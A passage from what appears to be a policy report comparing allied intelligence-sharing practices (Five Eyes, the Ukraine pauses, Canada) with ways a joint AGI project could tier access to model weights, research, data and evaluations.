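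The signals-intelligence agencies kept working together. The report that shows New Zealand's analysts relying on British and American traffic covers 1985–86, the year after the ban. In 1989 New Zealand opened a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications and shared the results with the other four countries. The journalist Nicky Hager interviewed staff of New Zealand's agency for his 1996 book *Secret Power* and concluded that its exchange with the NSA had survived largely intact. The United States seems to have cut mainly its reports for New Zealand's ministers and armed forces, and evidently found it harder to give up an exchange that also served the NSA.

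Some of the restrictions lasted more than two decades. An American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010 dates the full restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009. New Zealand had written the ban into law in 1987 and has never repealed it, so the restrictions failed to change its policy. They may have worked better as a warning to other allies considering similar bans.

### Two interruptions for Ukraine

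Ukraine was not among the NSA's 33 Third Parties in 2013. It began receiving a great deal of American intelligence because of the Russian invasion, without a core member's status or decades of exchange behind it.

On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House. Within days the United States suspended military aid, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed a pause in intelligence sharing. The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the pause, Ukraine lost targeting information and access to some commercial satellite images that it received through the US government. Unnamed officials gave differing accounts of whether missile warnings continued. Originator control also prevented allies from passing on the American intelligence they already held without US permission.

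The recovery may have taken much longer than the pause. *Віткофф і Кушнер заперечують припинення передачі розвідданих Україні*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, cites American press accounts that sharing had returned to its earlier level by August 2026.

In October 2026 Trump wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries. On 9 October he announced a purchase of Russian diesel, and that weekend his envoys met Ukrainian and European officials in Miami. CNN reported that the administration had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing and European purchases of American weapons for Ukraine. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026) attributes CNN's report to two unnamed European officials. The Washington Post, citing one unnamed source, described a threat to end all intelligence sharing immediately,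 according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026).

Russian ballistic missiles then struck Kyiv without the usual warning from Ukraine's partners, Zelensky said. By 14 October Ukrainian units were also losing their connections to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, on drones and vehicles moving faster than about 100 miles per hour, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026). The limits began to loosen the same day, but Lucas (2026), in *Ukraine War, Day 1,698*, reports reduced speeds until the weekend. On 18 October Zelensky told NBC that the Americans had restored the missile warnings after three days without them, according to CNA's *Zelenskyy tells NBC 'thankful' US has unblocked intelligence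 sharing*.

The evidence that Washington deliberately slowed Starshield is fairly strong. The Daily Beast's *White House Leak Reveals Sneaky Gift to Putin* relays a Reuters report in which two American sources and a Western official, all unnamed, said the White House had told the Pentagon to slow the service. Musk's statement fits their account, though he had an interest in shifting blame away from his company. He wrote that the US government owned and controlled the system and that the military, and ultimately Trump, decided any limits. American officials told the Ukrainians there had been a glitch, and the administration denied ordering any restriction.

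The evidence about the missile warnings is more mixed. Trump denied on the record that the United States had stopped sharing. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that American military intelligence was still arriving and that the type of Russian weapon might explain the delay, according to Raufoglu, in *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv*. Kurt Volker, a former American envoy to Ukraine, had heard that cloud cover had hidden a launch from American satellites, though he could not verify it. Security officials in several countries, including Ukraine, who were also unnamed, told the New York Times that key American intelligence was still arriving, according to UNIAN's *Європейські лідери готові подвоїти допомогу Україні на тлі скандалу з Трампом*.

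The Pulse of NH's *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support*, a reprint of an ABC News report, cites a Ukrainian source who said that some warnings did arrive on the night of 14 October, but late. Cloud cover would probably explain a late warning better than three days of silence, because a ballistic missile soon climbs above the weather. A deliberate cut in one narrow category is plausible, especially after the reported threats, but nobody has established it.

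The dispute over the facts continued in December, when Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, told senators in a closed briefing that the United States had never stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected at the briefing. A Punchbowl News reporter later explained that Witkoff meant the period since November 2025, when he began working on Ukraine. Jauns.lv's *Neērti jautājumi un asi iebildumi* (2026) quotes this clarification. That period excludes the March 2025 pause but includes the disputed days in October.

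Ukraine was exposed because it had no substitute for American intelligence. Analysts quoted by Raufoglu estimated that the United States had 300 to 500 military intelligence satellites, while European countries had 15 to 20 reconnaissance satellites. But the pressure achieved little. Ukraine stopped hitting Russian energy sites for three days, then resumed when Russia kept attacking its power grid. Zelensky said the warnings came back anyway.

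Starshield also shows how quickly the owner of a hosted service can reduce it. SpaceX gave the Ukrainians no notice, according to ABC's source, and the users could only wait. The United States could not have slowed the system this way if Ukraine had run it on its own equipment. A state with only hosted access to a joint project's AI would be similarly vulnerable.

### Partners that hold back from Washington

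Partners also withhold intelligence from the United States when they object to how the Americans might use it. In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean and killing the people aboard, saying the boats were carrying drugs. Britain has territories in the region and had long helped the Americans locate suspected drug boats so that the US Coast Guard could stop them. On 11 November CNN reported that Britain had stopped supplying this intelligence more than a month earlier because it considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit in them.

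CNN relied on unnamed sources for its report that Britain had paused sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats. The British government declined to discuss intelligence matters, and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false. The reported pause covered only the boats, and nothing in CNN's account suggested that the main exchange between GCHQ and the NSA had changed. The pause has not been officially confirmed, so it has no official end date. CNN reported that Canada had taken a narrower approach, continuing to work with the Coast Guard but telling the Americans not to use Canadian intelligence for strikes on the boats.

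In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. They now sometimes withheld information, and they considered whether the Americans might use it politically or in ways that violated human rights. They would not say what they had withheld. They also said that working relations with the American services remained good, and that cooperation among a group of European services was growing. They decided what to share case by case and did not suspend sharing altogether.

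Germany had already shown that a Third Party could set conditions. In May 2015, during the parliamentary inquiry into the NSA's search terms, the BND stopped giving the NSA internet data from its station at Bad Aibling. It wanted the Americans to justify each search term, which they had not done for internet searches. Interception of phone calls and faxes continued, and German media reported early in 2016 that the internet exchange had resumed.

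These partners applied something like originator control before sharing anything. Once the Americans have a boat's position, Britain has little practical means of stopping them from bombing it, whatever the document's marking. Withholding the position is much more reliable. The hub therefore depends on its partners' trust as well, and a partner can quietly withdraw some of that trust.

### Canada's place in the core

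In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the effort, reported that Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, had proposed removing Canada from the Five Eyes. Trump was then threatening Canada with tariffs and saying that it should become an American state. According to Capital Brief's *Trump advisor pushes to axe Canada from Five Eyes, sources tell FT*, Navarro declined to comment before publication but then denied the report and said the United States "would never ever jeopardise our national security" with allies like Canada. No public action followed, and Canada remained a member.

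In August 2025 CBS News, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had ordered American agencies in July not to share intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations with any of the other four Five Eyes members. The order reportedly left other channels open, including diplomatic ones and the sharing of military intelligence that helped Ukraine's defence. If the report is right, the Americans used an ordinary NOFORN restriction to exclude their closest allies from intelligence on a subject in which Britain in particular had a large stake.

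In November 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, restricted military dealings with Canada in a classified memo. *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in Newsday, relies on unnamed officials for the memo's existence, and the Post had not seen the text. But a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, all but confirmed it. NDTV's *Pentagon Imposes Limits On Military Ties With Canada Amid Strained Relations* quotes him saying that "this guidance" did not affect intelligence cooperation, the joint air-defence command or work through NATO. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the memo discouraged informal and social contact, such as attending conferences, without permission.

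That restriction could still affect intelligence over time, because Canada's ties with the American agencies probably depend on personal contact, as GCHQ's do. Officials who seldom meet will find it harder to settle who covers which target, even if all the formal channels stay open.

An unnamed official from one of the Five Eyes countries told the Post that the United States had given no formal sign of a change, but that American officials had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms". Canada's quarrel with Washington is one possible reason, but Americans were also sharing less with each other. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said that sharing with Congress and between federal agencies had slowed and in some cases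 stopped for a time. Congress, for instance, briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the American attack on Iran in June 2025, because her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Partners may simply have received less because American agencies were producing and circulating less intelligence overall.

### Does politics rarely disrupt these ties?

In the 2009 interview with NSA's newsletter, the foreign affairs official said that political disturbances "rarely" disrupted the agency's relationships. The official credited the secrecy of the ties and the serious intelligence gaps that each side was filling for the other. The official worked for the office that managed these relationships and had some interest in describing them as stable.

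The history before 2009 mostly supports the claim. New Zealand's quarrel with the United States was as serious as any between core members, yet their signals-intelligence agencies apparently kept working together throughout. Later evidence partly supports it too. Germany kept cooperating after it learned that the NSA had targeted its chancellor's phone. When documents leaked by Teixeira in 2023 showed Americans listening to South Korean officials, South Korea's government called many of the documents fabricated, and its president made a state visit to Washington the same month.

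But the official's claim was about *foreign* political disturbances, mainly trouble in the partners' capitals and between states. In the Ukrainian cases the disturbance came from the White House. The NSA can outlast a hostile minister abroad by keeping quiet, but it has to obey its own president. The 2025 pause took days to impose and did not depend on anyone at the working level losing trust in the Ukrainians.

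The official's two reasons also gave Ukraine little protection. The Americans gained from the exchange, but they could do without it for a week far more easily than Ukraine could do without missile warnings. Secrecy couldn't protect the relationship either, because both presidents discussed it on television. New Zealand's signals intelligence was better protected because the NSA used it and few politicians knew the details. The American reports that New Zealand received had neither advantage, and Washington cut them.

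Politics has rarely ended these relationships, but it has repeatedly narrowed them. The British, Dutch and German restrictions each removed one kind of material and left the rest in place, so counting only complete ruptures would make the system look steadier than it is. Such limits let a partnership survive a dispute, but they also make withholding easier, because neither side has to risk the whole relationship.

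Rogan (2026), in the opinion column *Election over, Israel-UK intelligence cooperation will thrive again*, predicted that strained intelligence ties between Britain and Israel would recover once Israel's election was over. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) is less optimistic, describing allies that are reassessing their vulnerabilities and moving towards greater autonomy. Greater autonomy would be harder to reverse than a suspension. Ukraine's warnings could resume within days because the satellites and links were still in place, but a partner that has built its own alternative has less reason to come back.

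## Can AI model weights and research be shared by tier?

When the United States paused intelligence for Ukraine in 2025, much of what the Ukrainians already held soon went out of date. An AGI project could end a member's hosted access just as quickly, but it could not take back a copy of the weights. Whether members can share an asset by tier depends on whether they can divide it into separately useful parts, withdraw access later, and notice misuse, and on how fast it loses value.

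### Weights

An intelligence report is easy to adapt for different levels of access because someone can rewrite it. The NSA can remove a phone number from a threat report, and police can still use the report to stop a suspect's van. Model weights are harder to adapt because half the file is useless on its own, and engineers have no dependable way to remove one kind of knowledge, such as how to attack computer networks, while leaving the rest intact.

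The nearest equivalent of a tear line would be to give outer members a different model, either an older one or a smaller one trained for them. The project could not safely give them its best model with restrictions built in. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, anyone who obtained the weights could remove those restrictions.

If a state had its own copy of the model weights, the other members could not see what it did with them. Originator control would help little, because the state could misuse the model on its own computers without passing it to anyone. The state would also learn something about the project's research. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

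Weights also stay useful for longer than most intercepts. A model loses commercial value when a better one appears, but it can still do everything it could before. If it was good at breaking into networks, it stays dangerous until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. A project could share old weights more widely than new ones, but only after checking what harm the old model could still do.

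### The arithmetic of copies

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each site with a copy has a 2% chance of having it stolen in any one year, independently of the other sites. The chance that all *n* sites keep their copies safe for the year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance over five years |
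|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | about 40% |
| 14 | about 25% | about 76% |

If fourteen states each held a copy of the weights, the chance of theft would be about one in four each year. Bringing the total back down to 2% would require cutting the annual risk at each site to about 0.14%.

The 2% figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies could replace it with a real one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because spies do not announce their successes, and victims may not know about a theft or may not disclose it.

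The sites would not be independent or equally safe either. If all fourteen ran the same software, one flaw could expose them together. Thefts would cluster in the same years, so the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than 25%. But thieves look for the weakest target. If thirteen sites stayed at 2% and the worst-guarded one had a 10% risk, the yearly chance of a theft somewhere would be about 31%.

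Hosted access lets new members use the model without new copies of the weights. Fourteen states could use a model running at one site, and in this example the yearly risk of losing the weights would stay at 2%. Someone who stole a member's password could use the model until the host noticed, but would not have the weights. The host can set quotas, give one member's cyber-defence agency functions that other users lack, and change these limits within minutes. The host also sees the requests, so it has some chance of noticing misuse, although a harmful request can look like a legitimate one.

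Hosted access still gives away some knowledge permanently. Users can train another model on the answers, a practice developers call distillation, and they can sometimes work out how the hosted model was built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reproduce. Hosting also has a drawback for members, because the host can see their requests, and an intelligence agency would be reluctant to enter its secrets into a computer that another state controls.

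A compromise would be to run the model in the member's own country on hardware that keeps the weights locked inside. *AI Security Priorities* includes this kind of hardware-enforced protection among its research aims, partly so that AI could run in highly sensitive national-security settings. The host would probably no longer see the member's requests. Each sealed machine would also be another site to defend, though perhaps a much safer one.

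### Grades of security

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* graded protection by the attackers it should stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- **Level 4:** most ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies.
- **Level 5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable states, though RAND claims only that such a defence would be plausible.

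A joint AGI project would probably be a top-priority target, so every site with its weights would need Level 5. The industry has not reached that level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to Level 3, and others have made no public commitment. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach Level 5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for data centres.

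A project could use these levels to decide who holds a copy of the weights. A state that could not meet Level 5 would get hosted access, however much it had paid. American disclosure officers already judge whether a foreign recipient will protect a secret, but a published standard, which the members could write together, would let a rejected member see what it had to fix. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that even rivals could develop common standards for securing weights, and ways for outsiders to verify that security, without revealing the weights or the details of anyone's defences.

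Guarding the building would not be enough, because training a large model takes many teams, which gives many people access to the weights, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In a joint project those people would be citizens of several states, so even a single site would have some of the problems the NSA had with integrees.

### Insights, training code and data

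Algorithmic insights are harder to sort into tiers than weights because they exist in several forms, including code, documents and researchers' memories. The project can divide them by topic, but it can't take back an insight that someone remembers. Misuse is also very hard to detect, since a state that suddenly trains a better model may have discovered the method itself. Participants in the RAND workshop observed that some of the most important insights are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

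Knowing these methods saves a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a partner cut off from new insights for two years would need about eight times as much computing as the core to get the same result, assuming it discovered nothing itself. The RAND team describe insights as the capacity to build frontier AI, whereas stolen weights provide the use of one model. But a training method is of little use to a state without enough chips, data and engineers. The members with the most chips would therefore be best able to use an insight, and they are also the members the project would most need to avoid offending.

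RAND grades protection for insights on a matching scale of five levels. At Level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and at Level 4 computers enforce the boundaries between them. At Level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments or do this work remotely, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, so these rules would slow them down. The rules would be especially awkward in a joint project, where seconded staff have homes and employers in other countries.

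The project's own AI could also weaken the compartments. An internal assistant that can read the whole codebase might answer a question using a file that the person asking isn't cleared to open.

The levels rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts, almost all from security. Only one had expertise in AI research, so the scale is probably a better guide to what protection requires than to how much it would hinder research. An organisation can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of Level 4 for weights and Level 2 for insights. That combination might suit a joint project because its researchers could talk fairly freely, but the insights needed to build the next model would be less protected than the current model's weights.

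Training code is easier to control than ideas. A full pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, which makes it harder to carry away. The project can let a partner's staff work on one part of it, on the core's computers, and close their accounts when they leave. Logs would show which files they opened but not what they later did with the knowledge. The code also loses value as chips and methods change.

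Training data comes in separate collections, so it is simple to divide, and much of it keeps its value for years. Members could use a collection on the host's computers without copying it. Sharing is harder when a member contributes its own data, such as health records, and wants originator control over it, because training blends all the collections into one set of weights. A member that changed its mind could insist that the project delete its records, but the project could not easily remove their influence from the model. If the project promised to honour such requests in full, every contributor would have a veto over the whole model.

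### Teaching partners to break codes

The NSA faced a more similar choice when it decided how much to teach other agencies about breaking codes. A partner can use that skill on any target, including the United States, and nobody can take it back. Algorithmic insights are most like codebreaking skill, because both need trained people and equipment before they produce anything. Weights are riskier to share because the recipient can use them immediately.

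*Third Party Nations: Partners and Targets*, an article in the NSA's internal journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, is mostly a dialogue. The "Conservative" opposes loosening the limits on exchanges with Third Parties, and the "Liberal" supports it. The Conservative has the last word on most topics, which may show where the author's sympathies lay. The Black Vault's list of declassified papers, *Cryptologic Quarterly Articles*, dates the article to winter 1989, and the NSA released it with many redactions in 2007.

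The two disagree about whether withholding help achieves anything. The Liberal points out that published research is spreading knowledge of codes faster than ever and that anyone can buy good cipher equipment cheaply, so a little more help for selected partners could hardly matter. The Conservative replies that there is a wide gap between public methods and those agencies actually use, and that help narrows it even if the partner could in theory have worked everything out alone.

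The same gap exists in AI. A published paper rarely contains everything a laboratory needs to make a method work at full scale, and a seconded researcher could bring home what is missing. The Liberal could cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests with reportedly about a tenth of the computing power. But DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek spent less to catch up than the leaders spent to get ahead, but it still needed a great deal of money and skill.

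The Conservative's main fear is that partners will learn to defend themselves. An agency that understands how others break codes can make better codes, and the NSA will then be able to read less. A strong AI model could have a similar effect by helping a partner find and fix software flaws that the core's intelligence agencies could otherwise use to spy on it. This would be a benefit for a project meant to protect its members, but those agencies might lobby to keep the outer tiers' access weak.

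In *Third Party Nations*, the Liberal says that whenever the NSA has made tighter security rules a condition of an exchange, the Third Party has adopted them and, as far as anyone can tell, obeyed them. The Conservative answers that states have "neither friends nor enemies", only interests, and will break a promise when it suits them. In an AGI project, the Liberal would be right about security rules for buildings and computers, because inspectors can check them. The Conservative's worry would still apply to how a state used the model, because an inspector could not easily rule out that it had run its copy for a forbidden purpose.

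They also differ over how long allies stay allies. The Liberal thinks the United States needs more capable friends as its own relative power declines. The Conservative warns that today's ally may not remain one, and that Japan, China and India are as likely to be competitors as allies in the next century. This caution proved sensible about China but unnecessary about Japan. Handing over weights is a permanent decision that relies on this kind of forecast, whereas an owner who hosts the model can change an ally's access if the forecast proves wrong.

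The Conservative also complains that help given as a diplomatic favour leads to ever larger requests, turning a modest agreement into a significant transfer of technology in about five years. The Liberal considers it parochial to rule out such bargaining when partners already know the help is available. A partner in the AGI project might start with hosted access, then ask for higher limits, then for a machine on its own soil, and finally for the weights. The founders could make these requests easier to refuse by writing the conditions for each step into the agreement.

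Finally, the Liberal argues that the NSA needs its partners' help because its targets are multiplying faster than its resources. The Conservative would concentrate on the most important targets and rely more on other kinds of intelligence for the rest. A joint AGI project is less able to do without help, because a core that could pay for everything itself would have little reason to invite partners. The core therefore has to offer partners something valuable.

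The author concludes that the disagreement is partly philosophical and that readers will probably keep the opinions they started with. But the author also lists a factual question, whether knowledge now spreads so fast that the usual ways of judging the risk of sharing are obsolete. For AI the answer depends on the insight. RAND's researchers note that some give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. A project gains little by hiding the short-lived ones from its partners, and it would need fewer compartments if it concentrated on protecting the rest.

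### Evaluation results, safety research and warnings

Evaluation results, safety research and security warnings are much more like intelligence reports than model weights are. Authors can rewrite these documents for different readers, and many become less sensitive with time. The supplier often benefits too when the recipient uses them, so there is less misuse to watch for.

Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way of sorting such information in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* An AISI is an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the network links the institutes of several countries. For each item, an institute would ask whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The answers produce three groups:

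- **"No Brainers":** institutes should share these by default. They include standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **"Gray Area":** institutes should decide case by case. This group includes early safety research, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed testing methods, and results for models already released.
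- **"High Trust":** institutes should not share these with the network by default, though they might share some with a trusted ally. They include access to unreleased models and their test results, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets.

Test results move from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" when the company releases the model. An AGI project could apply the same rule to its tiers, giving the core full results before release and other members fuller summaries afterwards. But a government deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous model would need some warning before release, so the outer tiers should at least receive the main conclusion early.

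Bucknall and colleagues asked what rivals such as the United States and China could safely work on together. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged that cooperating on shared protocols and verification research would be easier than cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means using technical methods to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.

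Thurnherr and Bucknall's team agree that software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect platform, probably exposes nothing sensitive. Thurnherr means this kind of software when he calls infrastructure a "No Brainer". Bucknall's team considers infrastructure one of the riskier areas, but they also include shared computing clusters, which a rival could use to build stronger models.

Both also describe a danger in sharing detailed testing methods. Testers use techniques that draw out a model's full abilities, and those techniques can also improve the model for other users. One well-known example is telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and which developers have since built into the instructions for some reasoning models.

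An AGI project should share its safety findings widely even if the weights stay with the core members, because an accident in one country can harm others. The United States acted on this reasoning in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. The Americans benefited if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off without orders, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. An AGI project would benefit in the same way if other developers used its methods for keeping AI systems under human control.

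Sharing also saves work. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), companies that tell one another about accidents and near-misses learn faster from failures. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which were already public, so neither company had to hand over its weights.

The main objection to sharing safety research widely is that it can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models better behaved and much more useful. A leading state might reasonably keep such a method to itself for a while. This is a good reason to review safety papers before release, but not to restrict all of them. The project could share safety findings with every member by default and list the exceptions, as the Five Eyes do with signals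 intelligence. It could also give each exception an expiry date.

Voluntary promises by companies would not guarantee this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, under which the company aims to tell governments about models that pose a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. It may share information such as test results and plans for reducing the danger. The reviewers gave the company half marks for sharing information, partly because it relied on words such as "may" and "aim to". A founding treaty could make such sharing mandatory.

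Security warnings lose value fastest and are the easiest to rewrite. A report on an attempted theft might describe exactly how the intruders got in, which could help others try again, so Thurnherr would keep detailed versions out of the network. A shorter version could tell every member what to repair, and the project could release the details to more members after the repairs.

### One way to sort the assets

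The table applies these judgements to a hypothetical project. Core members run its computing sites together. Partners contribute money, chips or researchers, while outer members accept the project's safety rules and mainly want to use the model.

| Asset | Core | Partner | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Joint control of one or two Level 5 sites | None, or an older model that has passed a fresh danger check | None, or a small model built for wide release |
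| Training code | All of it, divided among compartments | The parts its staff work on, on the core's computers | None |
| Algorithmic insights | By compartment | Those its own researchers need, and short-lived ones | Whatever the project publishes |
| Training data | All collections, used on site | Its own contributions and shared collections | Its own contributions |
| Hosted access | Full abilities, with logging | Full abilities except the most dangerous, which need approval for each use | A restricted version with a quota |
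| Evaluation results | Everything, before release | Results and main dangers before release, without the sensitive methods | Main conclusion before release, summary afterwards |
| Safety research | Everything | Everything except listed exceptions | The same as partners |
| Security warnings | Full detail at once | Enough detail to check and repair its own systems | A rewritten warning at the same time |

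Even the core members would not each hold a copy of the weights. Five national copies would raise the illustrative risk from 2% to 9.6% a year, while one backup site would raise it only to about 4%. Joint control would also prevent any member from taking the model for itself, as long as the staff and guards did not all answer to the host government.

The entry for partners' hosted access is the most debatable. If partners had to ask permission for each sensitive use, they would reveal to the core what they were working on, and in an emergency they might not get an answer in time. The project could approve some defensive uses in advance, such as searching a partner's own power-grid software for flaws, and review the records later.

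Few states would fit into one column. A country with excellent safety researchers and few chips could work in the core's safety teams while using only the restricted model. The core would risk little by telling that country about new training methods, because the country could not use them on a large scale, but the core would have to reconsider if the country started buying chips.

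## How is access to frontier AI already being graded among allies?

The United States and its leading AI companies have been grading access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, since 2025. Intelligence ties have had little influence on their decisions. When Washington barred foreigners from two leading models in June 2026, it made no exception for Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

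Governments and companies have graded access by country, by vetted organisation and by capability, sometimes combining these methods. Tiering by country depends on a person's nationality or a company's home state. Tiering by vetted organisation gives access to particular companies or agencies after checks, much as an intelligence compartment is open only to particular people. Tiering by capability gives different users different versions of one model, for instance one that blocks requests for help with hacking and one that allows them.

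### The Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which graded countries for buying advanced AI chips. Buyers in eighteen allied countries faced few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other states under American arms embargoes had almost no chance of a licence. Most other countries were in a middle tier, where each could import roughly 50,000 high-end chips through 2027 before its buyers needed special approval.

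The rule's top tier contained all thirteen of America's partners in the Fourteen Eyes, plus Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. No other American AI policy has matched the intelligence agencies' ranking of states so closely. But the rule gave Spain and New Zealand the same rights, although only New Zealand is in the Five Eyes. It also put Israel, a Third Party, and Singapore, a founding member of the Pacific group, in the middle tier. The lists probably overlap because both favour close allies that can protect sensitive technology.

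The rule also extended export controls to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the largest developers could reach. An American developer could send such weights to a company from the top tier without a licence but needed one for most other destinations, and Commerce planned to refuse most applications. The rule did not restrict hosted access to these models.

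On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rule would have let a German firm buy chips that a Polish firm in the same single market could not. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the administration's policy of not enforcing the rule, so the tiers had no practical effect.

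The NSA ranks its partners too, but in secret, so a Third Party rarely learns exactly how it compares with the others. The Commerce Department published its ranking, so every country in the middle tier could see which countries ranked higher. A joint project that published its tiers would probably get the same complaints.

### Glasswing and OpenAI's two tracks

By the spring of 2026 the companies themselves were grading access. In April Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company kept the model from the public but offered it, through Project Glasswing, to around 40 companies and other organisations to find and repair flaws in their own systems. At least two of these organisations were in the US federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on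 new cyber product* (2026).

Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing on 2 June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the company planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials worried that some partners Anthropic had chosen were too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, so the concern was about the company rather than the country.

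OpenAI combined vetting with tiering by capability. It made one version of its model widely available with strong safeguards, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on cyber work, to defenders vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 21 April it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 cyber-defence staff from across the federal government. Axios reported that OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes members the same week to get them vetted and signed up.

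An unnamed source said government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, so the other core members got an early invitation but no guarantee of access. OpenAI was also arranging access for American state governments, which put allies and states in much the same position.

Staged release predates the concern about Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners. The main change in 2026 was that the US government began to take part.

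### The order of 12 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for government testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the notice period from 90 days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI points out that the American government would see these models before any ally or other trusted partner.

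A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5, the more capable version, had a much smaller group of users. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both helped try to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order restricted a commercial service in the way a NOFORN marking restricts a document, by barring foreign nationals.

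The NSA can enforce NOFORN because it knows the nationality of everyone who uses its systems. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. A member of a joint project who wanted to exclude some nationalities from a hosted model would need identity checks in place before any emergency.

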